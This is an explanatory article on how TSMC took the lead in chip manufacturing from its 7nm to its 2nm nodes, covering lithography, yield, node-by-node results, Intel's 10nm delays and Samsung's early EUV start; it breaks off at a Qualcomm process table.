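# How TSMC took the lead in chip manufacturing, from 7nm to 2nm

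## What a process node is and what it takes to lead

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes computer chips that other companies design. Between 2018 and 2026 it overtook Intel and Samsung in the most advanced chip manufacturing, and almost all the processors that train and run the largest AI models now come from its factories. The industry measures progress in process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "7nm" or "N2". The most advanced node in volume production at a given time is called the leading edge.

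### Who makes the chips

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. A customer such as Apple or Nvidia designs a circuit under the foundry's rules for a given node, which set limits such as how close two wires may run, and sends over the finished layout. The foundry turns the layout into masks, processes silicon wafers and delivers the result. Intel's factories, by contrast, mainly made its own processors for decades, and Intel (2026) still describes itself as a company that both designs and manufactures. The two models overlap. Samsung makes chips for its own phones and for other companies, and as early as March 2014 Intel (2014) was demonstrating communication circuits on its 14nm process through a unit called Intel Custom Foundry.

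An integrated company can tune the process and the product to each other, but its factories fill up only if its own products sell, and a late process delays the whole product line. A foundry spreads the cost of a factory over many customers, but it has to attract and keep them. Customers can leave, though at some expense, because a layout drawn for one company's rules does not fit another's.

### What the number in the name means

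The number in a node's name used to be the size of real features on the chip. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* recounts that until the mid-1990s, a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) was about as long as the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Engineers named the node after these two dimensions. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which roughly halved a circuit's area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Then chipmakers began shortening gates faster than everything else, so that the 130nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, nothing in Intel's 22nm node measured 22 nm. Its gates were 26 nm long, its half-pitch was 40 nm, and its fins were 8 nm wide.

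More informative are two distances, the contacted gate pitch, which is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the smallest distance from one wire to the next. Their product is roughly the smallest area a transistor can occupy. The 22nm and 14nm pitches in the table come from Holt (2014), a slide deck for investors by Intel's head of manufacturing. TSMC's 16nm pitches come from Jones (2015), *IEDM Advanced CMOS Technology Platform Session*, a report on an industry conference. The figures for N3E, a 3nm-class node, come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). For 18A, named for 18 ångströms (1.8 nm), the gate pitch comes from Intel and the metal pitch from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*.

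| Node | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 22nm | 90 | 80 | 7,200 |
| TSMC 16nm | 90 | 64 | 5,760 |
| Intel 14nm | 70 | 52 | 3,640 |
| TSMC N3E | 48 | 23 | 1,104 |
| Intel 18A | 50 | 32 | 1,600 |

Intel's 14nm node had a minimum area more than a third smaller than TSMC's 16nm, a bigger difference than the names suggest. TSMC's N3E has tighter pitches than Intel's 18A, although the names imply 3nm and 1.8nm. Intel's own metal pitch rose from 30 nm at Intel 3 to 32 nm at 18A, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, an editorial on TelecomTV, Intel complained that some companies advanced their node names with little or no gain in density. The complaint was fair, though Intel had an obvious interest in making it.

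Density does not settle a ranking either, because customers also care about performance (speed at a given power) and power (consumption at a given speed), and the rankings on each can differ. For the 2nm-class nodes, Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of transistors per square millimetre in the densest logic cells: 313 million for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's equivalent. Yet Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, puts 18A first on performance. He starts from Apple's A9 phone chip, which Samsung made at 14nm and TSMC at 16nm with identical performance, then multiplies by the performance gains each company has announced for every node since. He adds Intel using a later comparison of processors. Measured chips have matched his extrapolation at a few points, but it deserves some caution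 because it still relies on the companies' own announcements.

That leaves volume and yield, the share of dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that work. Announcements of "production" are a poor guide to volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, Intel started 18A production in November 2025 on development lines in Oregon, while TSMC started N2 a month later at two volume factories. A customer who needs millions of chips would care more about the two factories than about Intel's one-month lead.

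### Printing a layer

A factory builds a chip layer by layer, and most layers are made in much the same way. A machine coats the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, with photoresist, a chemical that light alters. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask carrying the layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines. A developing chemical washes away part of the resist, an etching step cuts the exposed pattern into the material underneath, and the factory strips off the remaining resist. Recent processes have about a thousand steps, according to WikiChip Fuse.

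How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 bundles together everything else about the process, including the resist and the angle of illumination, and ASML puts its physical floor at 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in their advanced form use 193 nm light, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1.35 as their highest NA. With an aggressive k1 of 0.28:

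0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. The standard models have an NA of only 0.33, but the wavelength more than makes up for it, even at an easier k1 of 0.4:

0.4 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 16 nm

Doubling these half-pitches gives pitches of about 80 nm for DUV and 33 nm for EUV. Intel's 22nm node has an 80 nm metal pitch, which is right at the DUV limit. A single DUV exposure can't print the 52 nm pitch of Intel's 14nm node or TSMC's 64 nm pitch, because even at the minimum k1 of 0.25, the smallest pitch it can print is about 71 nm.

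### Multiple patterning and its price

Chipmakers get around the limit with multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser operations. A simple version splits the lines between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, recoats the wafer, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The two exposures must align precisely. If the second lands 3 nm to one side, each new line sits 3 nm too close to one neighbour and 3 nm too far from the other, which at these dimensions can cause a short circuit or a slow wire.

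Spacer patterning forms the lines without a second exposure. The factory prints sacrificial lines at, say, a 104 nm pitch and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film off the horizontal surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines, then removes the lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, so the pitch is now 52 nm, and a second round would halve it again. The walls need no separate alignment, but any error in the width of the sacrificial lines makes the gaps between the walls alternate between wide and narrow. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so making a circuit takes further masks to cut them, and the cuts must be aligned with the lines.

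Jones tried to estimate how much this added to Intel's 14nm process. He counted ten cut masks for the five tightest metal layers alone, and roughly 50% more masks and process complexity than at 22nm once he included the other changes. Intel put the rise in wafer cost at 29%, a figure he had "a really hard time reconciling" with his count. His total is an outsider's reconstruction, so the true number may be lower, but it is clear enough that the process became more complex. Every added pass requires its own coating, etching and cleaning, and can introduce another flaw. It also keeps the wafer in the factory longer, so engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has worked.

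EUV can replace several of these passes with one, but the machines are slower. A DUV machine handles roughly 6,000 wafers a day and an EUV machine about 1,500, so on throughput alone EUV only breaks even on a layer that would otherwise need four DUV exposures. This helps explain why TSMC began its 7nm generation on DUV and brought EUV into volume production only in 2019. N3E's 23 nm metal pitch is already well below the 33 nm EUV limit worked out above. The newest machines, called High-NA EUV, raise the NA to 0.55, which at the same k1 lowers the half-pitch to about 10 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm.

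### Light from tin

An EUV machine gets its light from molten tin. A generator fires droplets of the tin into a vacuum chamber, where a powerful carbon dioxide laser hits them some 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma so hot that the atoms lose many of their electrons, and the resulting ions emit light with a wavelength of around 13.5 nm. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it on.

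Nearly all of the EUV light is lost before it reaches the wafer. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light travels through a near-vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors consist of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, but each mirror still absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it. The light bounces off ten mirrors and a reflective mask on its way to the wafer, and keeping 70% at each of those eleven reflections leaves about 2%.

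So the source has to be extremely bright, but brightness makes it less reliable, because the exploding droplets spray tin onto the mirror that collects the light. Hydrogen in the chamber slows the debris and turns deposits into a gas, but the mirror still dulls over weeks of use. ASML's 2006 prototype took 23 hours to expose one wafer. By 2022 a production machine could expose up to 200 an hour, though it used around ten times as much electricity as a DUV machine. An EUV photon also carries about fourteen times the energy of a DUV photon, so a given dose contains far fewer photons, and by chance some tiny holes still receive too few to print at all.

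### Fins and sheets

Smaller patterns help only if the transistors still switch off. In the older flat design, the gate lay on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. As channels got shorter, current leaked through silicon that the gate controlled poorly.

In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three of its sides. Intel introduced the design at 22nm in 2011. TechInsights' *Pat Gelsinger Takes us on a Trip Down Memory Lane* points out that each fin supplies a fixed gate width, about 70 nm in that process, so a designer who wants more current has to add a whole fin.

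A nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around, splits the channel into a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate around each one. Intel, which calls its version RibbonFET, says the full wrap allows precise control of the channel. Designers can also make the sheets wider or narrower instead of adding or removing fins. These transistors are hard to make because the factory must hollow out the spaces between sheets a few nanometres thick and fill them with gate material.

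### Yield

A simple model of yield assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random. A die of area A, on a process with defect density D, then collects A × D flaws on average, and the chance of collecting none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 90% | about 45% |
| 0.5 | about 61% | about 2% |

A phone processor is around 1 cm², while some data-centre GPUs approach the largest die that a standard machine can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer has room for perhaps 65 dies close to that limit. About 29 of them work if the process leaves 0.1 defects per cm², but only one works at 0.5 defects per cm². A maker of small chips could tolerate the higher defect rate for a while, but a maker of very large chips could not stay in business.

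The formula is crude. It can underestimate yield because real flaws cluster, which tends to spare more large dies than random scatter would. Many flaws are not fatal, because designers include spare memory rows or sell chips with a few cores disabled. The formula can also overestimate yield, because some dies fail when a whole step runs slightly off target, and a count of random defects doesn't include those failures.

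Even so, the model shows why a yield figure means little without a die size. When reports in early 2025 put the yield of Intel's 18A at 10%, Jones asked how big the die was and at what stage of development the yield had been measured. His sources told him the figure was wrong or old. In the formula, a 10% yield on a 1 cm² die corresponds to 2.3 defects per cm², which would be very poor. On an 8 cm² die, it corresponds to 0.29 defects per cm², which would mean the process was still some way from ready.

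### Intel in front, 2014

By most of these measures Intel was ahead in 2014. In slides for investors, Holt presented Intel's 14nm chips, which used its second generation of FinFETs, as the first in volume production at that node. He claimed a lead of about three and a half years over TSMC, Samsung and others in bringing FinFETs to volume. His dates for rivals were projections, but the claim proved about right. Samsung's FinFETs reached production in late 2014 and TSMC's improved 16nm version in the third quarter of 2015, three to four years after Intel's. Jones, reporting from the conference where the companies presented their processes, also judged Intel's 14nm the densest of its class.

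Yield was the weakness of Intel's 14nm process. Holt called it "healthy" on a chart whose lines were marked as not to scale. SemiWiki (2014) agreed that yields finally looked good but noted how long they had taken, and cited reports that TSMC was having less trouble with 16nm. Intel's chief executive had promised that Broadwell, the first 14nm processor, would ship by the end of 2013, but it launched in September 2014.

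## TSMC's nodes from N7 to N2 and its adoption of EUV

TSMC began making FinFETs in volume in 2015. By the spring of 2018 it was making 7nm chips in volume, while Intel was still struggling with its comparable 10nm process. The table lists the main steps from then to late 2026, with gains as reported by TSMC. A designer can take either the extra speed at the same power or the power saving at the same speed, but can't have both in full.

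| Node | Volume production | Main change | Stated gain | First large customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | Q2 2018 | Smaller pitches, DUV only | Over 16nm: 35% speed or 65% power; over 3× logic density | Apple, Huawei |
| N7+ | Q2 2019 | EUV on four layers | Over N7: 15–20% density | Huawei |
| N5 | Q2 2020 | EUV on more than ten layers | Over N7: 15% speed or 30% power; 1.8× logic density | Apple |
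| N6 | 2020 | N7's design rules, with some EUV | Over N7: 18% logic density | MediaTek |
| N4 | 2022 | Slightly shrunk N5 | Over N5: about 6% density | MediaTek, Apple |
| N3 | Q4 2022 | Double EUV exposures | Over N5: 10–15% speed or 25–30% power; 1.7× logic density | Apple |
| N3E | Q4 2023 | Looser, simpler N3 | Over N5: 18% speed or about a third of the power; 1.6× logic density | Apple |
| N2 | Q4 2025 | Nanosheet transistors | Over N3E: 10–15% speed or 25–30% power; 15% density | See below |

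### N7 and the first EUV layers

N7 changed little besides the dimensions. It was already TSMC's fourth FinFET node, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, and it used no EUV. Its tightest metal pitch was 40 nm, half the smallest pitch a single DUV exposure can print, so one round of spacer patterning was enough.

Customers moved to N7 quickly. Shilov (2018), in *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*, counted 18 tape-outs (finished layouts sent to the factory) in April 2018. By the end of the year TSMC had more than 40, and its 2018 annual report describes the production ramp as the fastest in the company's history. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, reported from a TSMC event that about two-thirds of the designs expected that year were for high-performance computing. The biggest early orders, though, were for phone chips such as Apple's A12 and Huawei's Kirin 980,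 which both went on sale that autumn.

TSMC then tried EUV in N7+, a variant of the already working N7 process that used EUV on four non-critical layers. In spring 2018, before risk production, N7+ test memory yielded as well as N7's. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ products were shipping in high volume, that yields were about the same as N7's, and that its EUV light sources were running at more than 250 watts in daily use.

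TSMC risked little by using EUV for N7+, because it could have kept selling N7 if the machines had broken down too often. Apple stayed on DUV in 2019, using an improved version of N7 for its A13 chip, and the first big N7+ order was for Huawei's Kirin 990 5G. So Apple, which is often credited with financing TSMC's new nodes, took no part in TSMC's first volume use of EUV.

N7+ had its own design rules, so moving a chip to it from N7 meant redrawing the chip. N6 used one more EUV layer than N7+ but kept N7's design rules. Customers could therefore move a working N7 design to N6 cheaply, and N6 stayed in use longer than N7+.

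### Was TSMC an early adopter?

Intel put far more money than TSMC into EUV, the technology whose early adoption is usually credited for TSMC's lead. In 2012, with EUV years behind schedule, ASML asked its three largest customers to help pay for it. Intel bought 15% of ASML for about €2.5 billion, TSMC 5% for €838 million, and Samsung 3% for €503 million. They also promised €1.38 billion for research on EUV and larger wafers, including €829 million from Intel. The stakes gave the companies no exclusive access, since ASML was to sell the resulting machines to everyone. Intel was the last of the three to use EUV in volume production.

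Samsung also has a good claim to have been ahead of TSMC, because it was first to announce production with EUV and first to sell a phone with an EUV chip. In October 2018 it announced that it had started production on a 7nm process with EUV. That month, Shilov reported only that TSMC had taped out its first customer chip on N7+. Samsung's Exynos 9825, an EUV chip, went on sale in the Galaxy Note 10 in August 2019, and Huawei unveiled the Kirin 990 5G in September.

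TSMC nevertheless described N7+ as the industry's first commercially available EUV technology. The narrower claim that it was the first in high volume can't be checked without wafer counts, which neither TSMC nor Samsung published. TSMC can fairly be called an early adopter of EUV compared with Intel, but that description is harder to justify compared with Samsung.

TSMC scaled up its use of EUV faster than Samsung. At its 2020 technology symposium, TSMC estimated that it had about half of all installed EUV machines and had produced about 60% of all EUV wafers. These are the company's own estimates, but its advantage over Samsung is much clearer in volume than in the dates of EUV adoption.

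### N5 and N4

N5 went into volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a year after N7+, with EUV on more than ten layers. At IEDM in December 2019, TSMC's engineers had reported that one EUV exposure could replace four or more DUV exposures in making cuts, contacts and metal lines. This saved enough exposures to make up for the slower speed of EUV machines.

N5 changed more at once than N7+ did. It shrank the pitches, used EUV much more widely and put a new material in some of the transistor channels. But TSMC already had a year of experience running EUV machines in volume.

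The lead product on N5 was Apple's A14 phone chip, which is unrelated to TSMC's later A14 node. Huawei had also ordered N5 chips, but US export rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020, which left Apple with most of the early output.

N4 followed in 2022 as a small shrink of N5. TSMC reports N4 revenue as 5nm, so its 5nm revenue includes Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes. The 5nm share of revenue in 2026 therefore includes some from newer and better processes than the original N5.

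### What went wrong with N3

The first version of N3 was the least successful of these nodes. A single standard EUV exposure is not enough for its 23 nm metal pitch, so TSMC had to return to multiple patterning, now with EUV. Analysts counted about 25 EUV layers in N3, some of which took two exposures. The extra exposures raised the cost and brought back the alignment problems that EUV had removed.

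N3 was also late for Apple, its main customer. TSMC started volume production in the last days of 2022, more than two and a half years after N5 and months too late for that autumn's iPhone. Apple used N4 that year and moved to N3 in September 2023 with the A17 Pro. Few large products followed, apart from Apple's M3 computer chips and some of Intel's PC processors.

Most customers had a good reason to wait for N3E, which TSMC had already promised. N3E widened the gate pitch from 45 to 48 nm and cut the EUV layers to about 19, which made it cheaper and easier to manufacture with good yields. Its design rules differed from N3's, so a company that started on N3 would have had to redraw its chip a year later to move to N3E. Many customers skipped N3 altogether, but Apple had less freedom to wait because it had a new phone to sell every September.

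N3 also did disappointingly little to shrink SRAM, the fast memory where processors keep data close at hand. SRAM stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. This cell measured 0.021 square micrometres on N5. It shrank by about 5% on N3, to 0.0199, but returned to 0.021 on N3E, the version of N3 that most customers used.

Logic circuits had been getting smaller partly because designers used fewer fins per transistor. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so they could not shrink this way. SRAM is also more sensitive to small random differences between transistors, which tend to grow as transistors shrink. A cell with badly matched transistors can lose its bit or fail to read correctly.

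The effect on a whole chip is large. TSMC's density figures for a typical chip assume that half the area is logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If the logic becomes 1.6 times denser and nothing else shrinks, the new area is

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.81

of the old one. The chip is then only about 23% denser overall, although its logic is 60% denser. TSMC's own estimate for N3E was about 30%, presumably because analog circuits shrink a little.

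### N2 and the slower pace

N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. It replaced the FinFET with the nanosheet transistor, the largest change to TSMC's transistors since 16nm. To compensate, TSMC shrank the dimensions only slightly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives the density gain over N3E as 15% for a typical chip and up to 20% for logic alone. SRAM density improved again, to about 38 million bits per square millimetre in a paper TSMC presented in 2024.

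TSMC also kept the power wiring on the front of the chip in N2. A16, a later node that keeps N2's design rules, moves it to the back. Intel introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power together in 18A.

TSMC was less cautious about starting N2 production. It normally begins a node with phone chips and other small designs, but it planned to ramp N2 at two new factories at once and include large processors from early on. AMD and MediaTek both announced N2 designs in 2025, and Apple was reserving much of the early capacity, according to press reports. TSMC does not break down N2's revenue by customer.

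Density gains have slowed. Going by the stated gains, logic became about 1.8 × 1.6 × 1.2 ≈ 3.5 times denser from N7 to N2, over seven and a half years. TSMC claimed a gain of more than three times for the move from 16nm to N7 alone, which took less than three years. Power efficiency gains held up better. At the same speed, an N2 circuit should need about a third of the power of an N7 one. TSMC took the lead when progress was getting harder for every chipmaker, and losing a year hurt a competitor more than it would have in the 1990s.

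### Small steps and phone orders

With the partial exception of N5, the nodes that went well each involved one large risk. N7 had smaller pitches but used familiar machines and transistors, N7+ introduced a new machine on a familiar node, and N2 introduced a new transistor with modest shrinkage. Changing one thing at a time mostly helps with diagnosis, because engineers know where to look first when yield drops. If three things are new, a fault in one can hide a fault in another, and each test takes weeks. With N3, TSMC pushed FinFETs and standard EUV close to their limits at the same time, and had to reverse some of those changes within a year.

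TSMC learned how to improve its new processes largely by making phone chips. Apple has bought every iPhone processor since 2016 from TSMC, and TSMC's annual reports for the early 2020s show that its largest customer, unnamed but generally taken to be Apple, provided about a quarter of its revenue. Apple's phone chips suit a new process because they are small, so enough of them work to be sold while the defect rate is still falling. Apple also orders millions of identical chips, which lets engineers separate flaws caused by random dirt from those that recur at the same spot and point to a fault in the process or the design.

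Apple's annual iPhone release puts added pressure on TSMC, because a process that isn't ready by summer has to wait a year for the next iPhone. The schedule also gives TSMC a reason to improve each node annually and creates demand for variants such as N4 and N3E.

None of this explains the lead by itself. Samsung also had phone orders, from its own handset business and from Qualcomm, and its yields were still poor. Large orders let a manufacturer learn quickly, but its process has to be good enough to keep the customer while it learns.

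### Revenue and plans in late 2026

TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each generation. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are from its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The latest figures are from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October 2026 earnings call.

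| Quarter | N2 | N3 | N5 | N7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | – | 26% | 34% | 14% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Q3 2026 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% |

N3 overtook N5 in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four years after its troubled start, with AI chips behind much of the growth. N2 accounted for 8% of revenue, compared with 6% for N3 at the same point after its own start, in the third quarter of 2023. In dollars, N2 was bringing in more than three times as much, largely because TSMC's total quarterly revenue had grown from $17.3 billion to $46.7 billion.

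New nodes are less profitable at first. TSMC expected N2 to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, and the margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter. The company seems less worried about demand than supply. It plans to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027, and chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that yields were good.

A16 was due to enter volume production in the second half of 2026. Its backside wiring should make it 8–10% faster than N2P, an improved N2, or reduce power use by 15–20%. TSMC intends it for large processors with dense power networks. In his prepared remarks on the July and October calls, Wei gave dates for A14 but did not mention A16, so A16's status at the end of the year is unclear.

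A14, which uses a second generation of nanosheets, should enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. TSMC promises 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power than N2, and close to 20% more density. The company is again spreading out the changes, so A14 arrives without backside power. Two variants follow in 2029. A13 shrinks every dimension to 97%, which saves about 6% of the area, and A12 adds backside power.

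Wei said in July that a 256-megabit test memory on A14 was yielding close to 90%. At N2's memory density, such an array would cover only about 0.07 cm², and in the simple yield formula a 90% yield on that area corresponds to roughly 1.5 defects per cm². The real test chip may well be larger, which would make the defect rate lower. Either way, the result is reasonable for a process still in development, but the defect rate is far too high for a big AI chip.

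### The dispute over High-NA EUV

TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV in volume production until 2030. Intel installed its first such machine in 2024, and some investors worry that TSMC is waiting too long. At TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, a shareholder asked whether the company had become overconfident and might end up like Intel, which had been slow to adopt standard EUV. Wei answered that TSMC had bought High-NA machines but that they cost too much to put into production for now, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency. When an analyst raised the issue again in October, Wei denied that adopting the machines later than competitors put TSMC at a disadvantage. He said that by 2030 the technology would be nearly mature and its cost suitable for volume production.

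A High-NA machine could in principle print N3E's metal lines in one exposure, which a standard machine can't. But it costs about $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, roughly twice as much as a standard one. Its optics also shrink the mask's image eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a standard mask covers only half the usual area, about 4.3 cm². A processor of 8 cm² would have to be printed in two halves that join exactly. TSMC and ASML want to solve this with masks twice as long. TSMC intends to begin using High-NA machines in 2030 with standard masks, build a pilot line for the longer masks in 2031 and have them in production by 2033.

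Waiting also costs TSMC money, because every layer that needs two standard exposures takes up twice the machine time, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. Shilov (2026) reported in July that ASML was planning price increases that could cost TSMC billions (*ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*).

Intel's delay in adopting EUV is an imperfect comparison for TSMC's use of a substitute for High-NA. Intel relied on a complicated DUV process that it could not get acceptable yields from, whereas TSMC's substitute, two exposures on a standard EUV machine, has been in volume production since N3. TSMC also announced EUV slightly after Samsung without being hurt by the delay.

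But that gap lasted months, and this one could last several years, during which a rival would be learning on real wafers. N3 also complicates Wei's argument, because double EUV exposures helped make its first version expensive and unpopular. His position depends on TSMC having become much better at double exposures since then. The next real evidence will come when A14 enters risk production in 2027.

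## Why Intel and Samsung fell behind

Intel first planned to make 10nm chips in 2015, three years before TSMC's comparable N7, but didn't sell them in volume until 2019. Samsung stayed closer to its schedule. It announced EUV production before TSMC and was the first to make nanosheet transistors commercially, but it lost Qualcomm's flagship phone chips.

### Intel's plan for 10nm

In September 2012 Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, expected 10nm processors in 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips* (Merritt, 2012) gives the date as "2015 or later" and reports that Intel planned to use DUV machines, with quadruple patterning on some layers. Bohr considered this "still economical". It was a reasonable bet at the time, because EUV was years behind schedule. In early 2015 he still believed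 that even 7nm chips could be made without EUV.

Intel's 10nm date was slipping by July 2015, when the company told investors to expect its first 10nm product, Cannon Lake, in the second half of 2017. Intel admitted that a new node now took it closer to two and a half years than two, according to a transcript of the call, *英特爾 (INTC) 2015 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2015).

Intel responded to the slower pace by planning a larger increase in density. *10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017), a set of slides by one of Intel's heads of process development, gives 10nm a density of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about 2.7 times the 37.5 million of 14nm. At Intel's old pace of doubling density every two years, a gain of 2.7 times takes about 2.9 years, so the larger increase would have kept Intel on that pace, provided 10nm arrived in 2017. Mistry also argued that, because multiple patterning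 was making each wafer more expensive, each wafer had to hold many more transistors for the cost per transistor to keep falling.

| Dimension | 14nm | 10nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 42 nm | 34 nm | 0.81 |
| Minimum metal pitch | 52 nm | 36 nm | 0.69 |
| Gate pitch | 70 nm | 54 nm | 0.77 |
| Height of a logic cell | 399 nm | 272 nm | 0.68 |

Designers build logic from standard cells, whose width is a multiple of the gate pitch. Shrinking the height and the gate pitch therefore reduced a cell's area to about 0.68 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52 of its former size, an ordinary doubling of density. Two changes to the layout provided the rest. Intel removed one of the two unused "dummy" gates between neighbouring cells, which saved about 20%, and moved the gate contacts to sit directly over the working transistor, which saved about 10% more:

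0.52 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.37

The inverse of 0.37 is the 2.7 of the target.

### What the factory had to make work

Intel's 36 nm metal pitch was only slightly tighter than the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's N7, but it was more expensive to make because it needed two rounds of spacer patterning instead of one. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, Intel used quadruple patterning for the fins and two metal layers, and double patterning for the gates and the next four metal layers. Errors from the first round of spacers carry over into the second, and the cuts that turn the lines into a circuit must be placed more precisely.

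Intel also switched from copper to cobalt in three layers of local wiring, the short connections closest to the transistors (Chikarmane, Hattendorf and colleagues, 2017, *A 10nm high performance and low-power CMOS technology*). A copper wire needs a lining to keep the copper out of the surrounding insulator, and in a very narrow wire the lining takes up much of the space. Copper atoms also drift when the current is dense. Cobalt can use a thinner lining and its atoms drift less, but manufacturers have to learn to deposit and polish it without leaving gaps.

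Putting contacts over the gate also risked short circuits. In earlier layouts the gate contact sat off to one side, where a small misalignment did little harm. Above the transistor, it is only nanometres from the contacts that carry current in and out, so a contact hole etched in slightly the wrong place causes a short. Manufacturers usually guard against this by capping the two kinds of contact with different materials, so that the etch that opens one leaves the other intact. This works only if the etch is very selective across billions of transistors.

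Intel has never published data on which step ruined the most chips, so accounts that blame cobalt or the contacts alone are guesswork. Intel was apparently still changing the transistor in the months when production was due to begin. Mistry's slides from March 2017 give a fin height of 53 nm, but the conference paper that December gives 46 nm.

### Two more years of delay

Mistry described 10nm as "on track" for the second half of 2017. Intel shipped some chips soon afterwards, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Has Banner Quarter, Announces 10nm Systems Available In 2019, Stock Tumbles* (2018), they were low-end dual-core processors, sold only in China, with the graphics switched off. Intel may have disabled the graphics, a large part of a small chip, because it had trouble making complete chips.

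In April 2018, as TSMC was starting volume production of N7, Intel postponed volume production of 10nm to 2019. In *英特爾 (INTC) 2018 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2018), a transcript of that month's earnings call, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, attributed the yield problems to multiple patterning and the defects it caused. He said some features took four, five or six layers of patterning to produce. He also thought Intel had "bit off a little too much" by aiming for a density gain of 2.7 times, compared with 2.4 for 14nm and, by his estimate, 1.5 to 2.0 for a typical foundry node.

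Krzanich left in June over a past relationship with an employee. On the next earnings call, in July, Intel promised that computers with 10nm chips would be in shops for the 2019 holiday season. Its chief engineer, Murthy Renduchintala, attributed the trouble with 10nm to the "revolutionary modules" that the density target required, according to *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). An analyst on the call said 18 months was a very long time to spend improving yield.

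Intel kept to its schedule this time, reporting in July 2019 that Ice Lake, a family of laptop processors, was shipping and that volume systems would follow for the holidays (Intel, 2019). Ice Lake was the first real volume on 10nm, about five years after 14nm, so density had in effect doubled every three and a half years. Server chips followed in April 2021 and desktop chips that November. By then Intel was calling the latest version of the process Intel 7.

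### The same again at 7nm

On the April 2018 call, Krzanich had also said he did not expect the problems of 10nm to recur at the next node, 7nm, because it would use EUV and Intel had cut the density target back to 2.4.

In July 2020 Intel (2020) announced that its 7nm processors would be about six months late and that yield was about twelve months behind its internal target. *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes* reports that Bob Swan, by then chief executive, told analysts Intel had found a "defect mode" that lowered yields and had traced its cause. The first 7nm PC processor was due in late 2022 or early 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). The products slipped by less than the yield, so Intel must have had slack in its schedule or been willing to start selling at lower yields.

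This second delay complicates Krzanich's account of the first, because it is hard to blame two failures in a row on a single bad target. Intel had dealt with both the lack of EUV and the density target, the two causes he gave, and still ended up a year behind on yield. The 7nm team did, however, have to learn EUV from scratch, on a new node and without a variant like N7+ to practise on.

Swan also said that Intel was preparing to use other companies' factories as a backup, but they soon became more than that. Meteor Lake, the first processor on Intel's 7nm process, by then renamed Intel 4, went on sale in December 2023. It was Intel's first product made with EUV, more than four years after N7+, and TSMC made most of the processor's other dies. In 2024 Intel outsourced the main processor dies of two PC families, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake, to TSMC. By that spring, outside foundries were making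 about 30% of Intel's wafers.

### Samsung's early starts

Samsung's 7nm process used EUV from the start, with no DUV version, so customers who wanted 7nm chips in volume in 2018 had to go to TSMC. Qualcomm, which designs the main processors for many Android phones, chose TSMC for its Snapdragon 855. It returned to Samsung for two generations and then left again.

| Qualcomm flagship | Announced | Process |
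|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 845 | December 2017 | Samsung 10nm |
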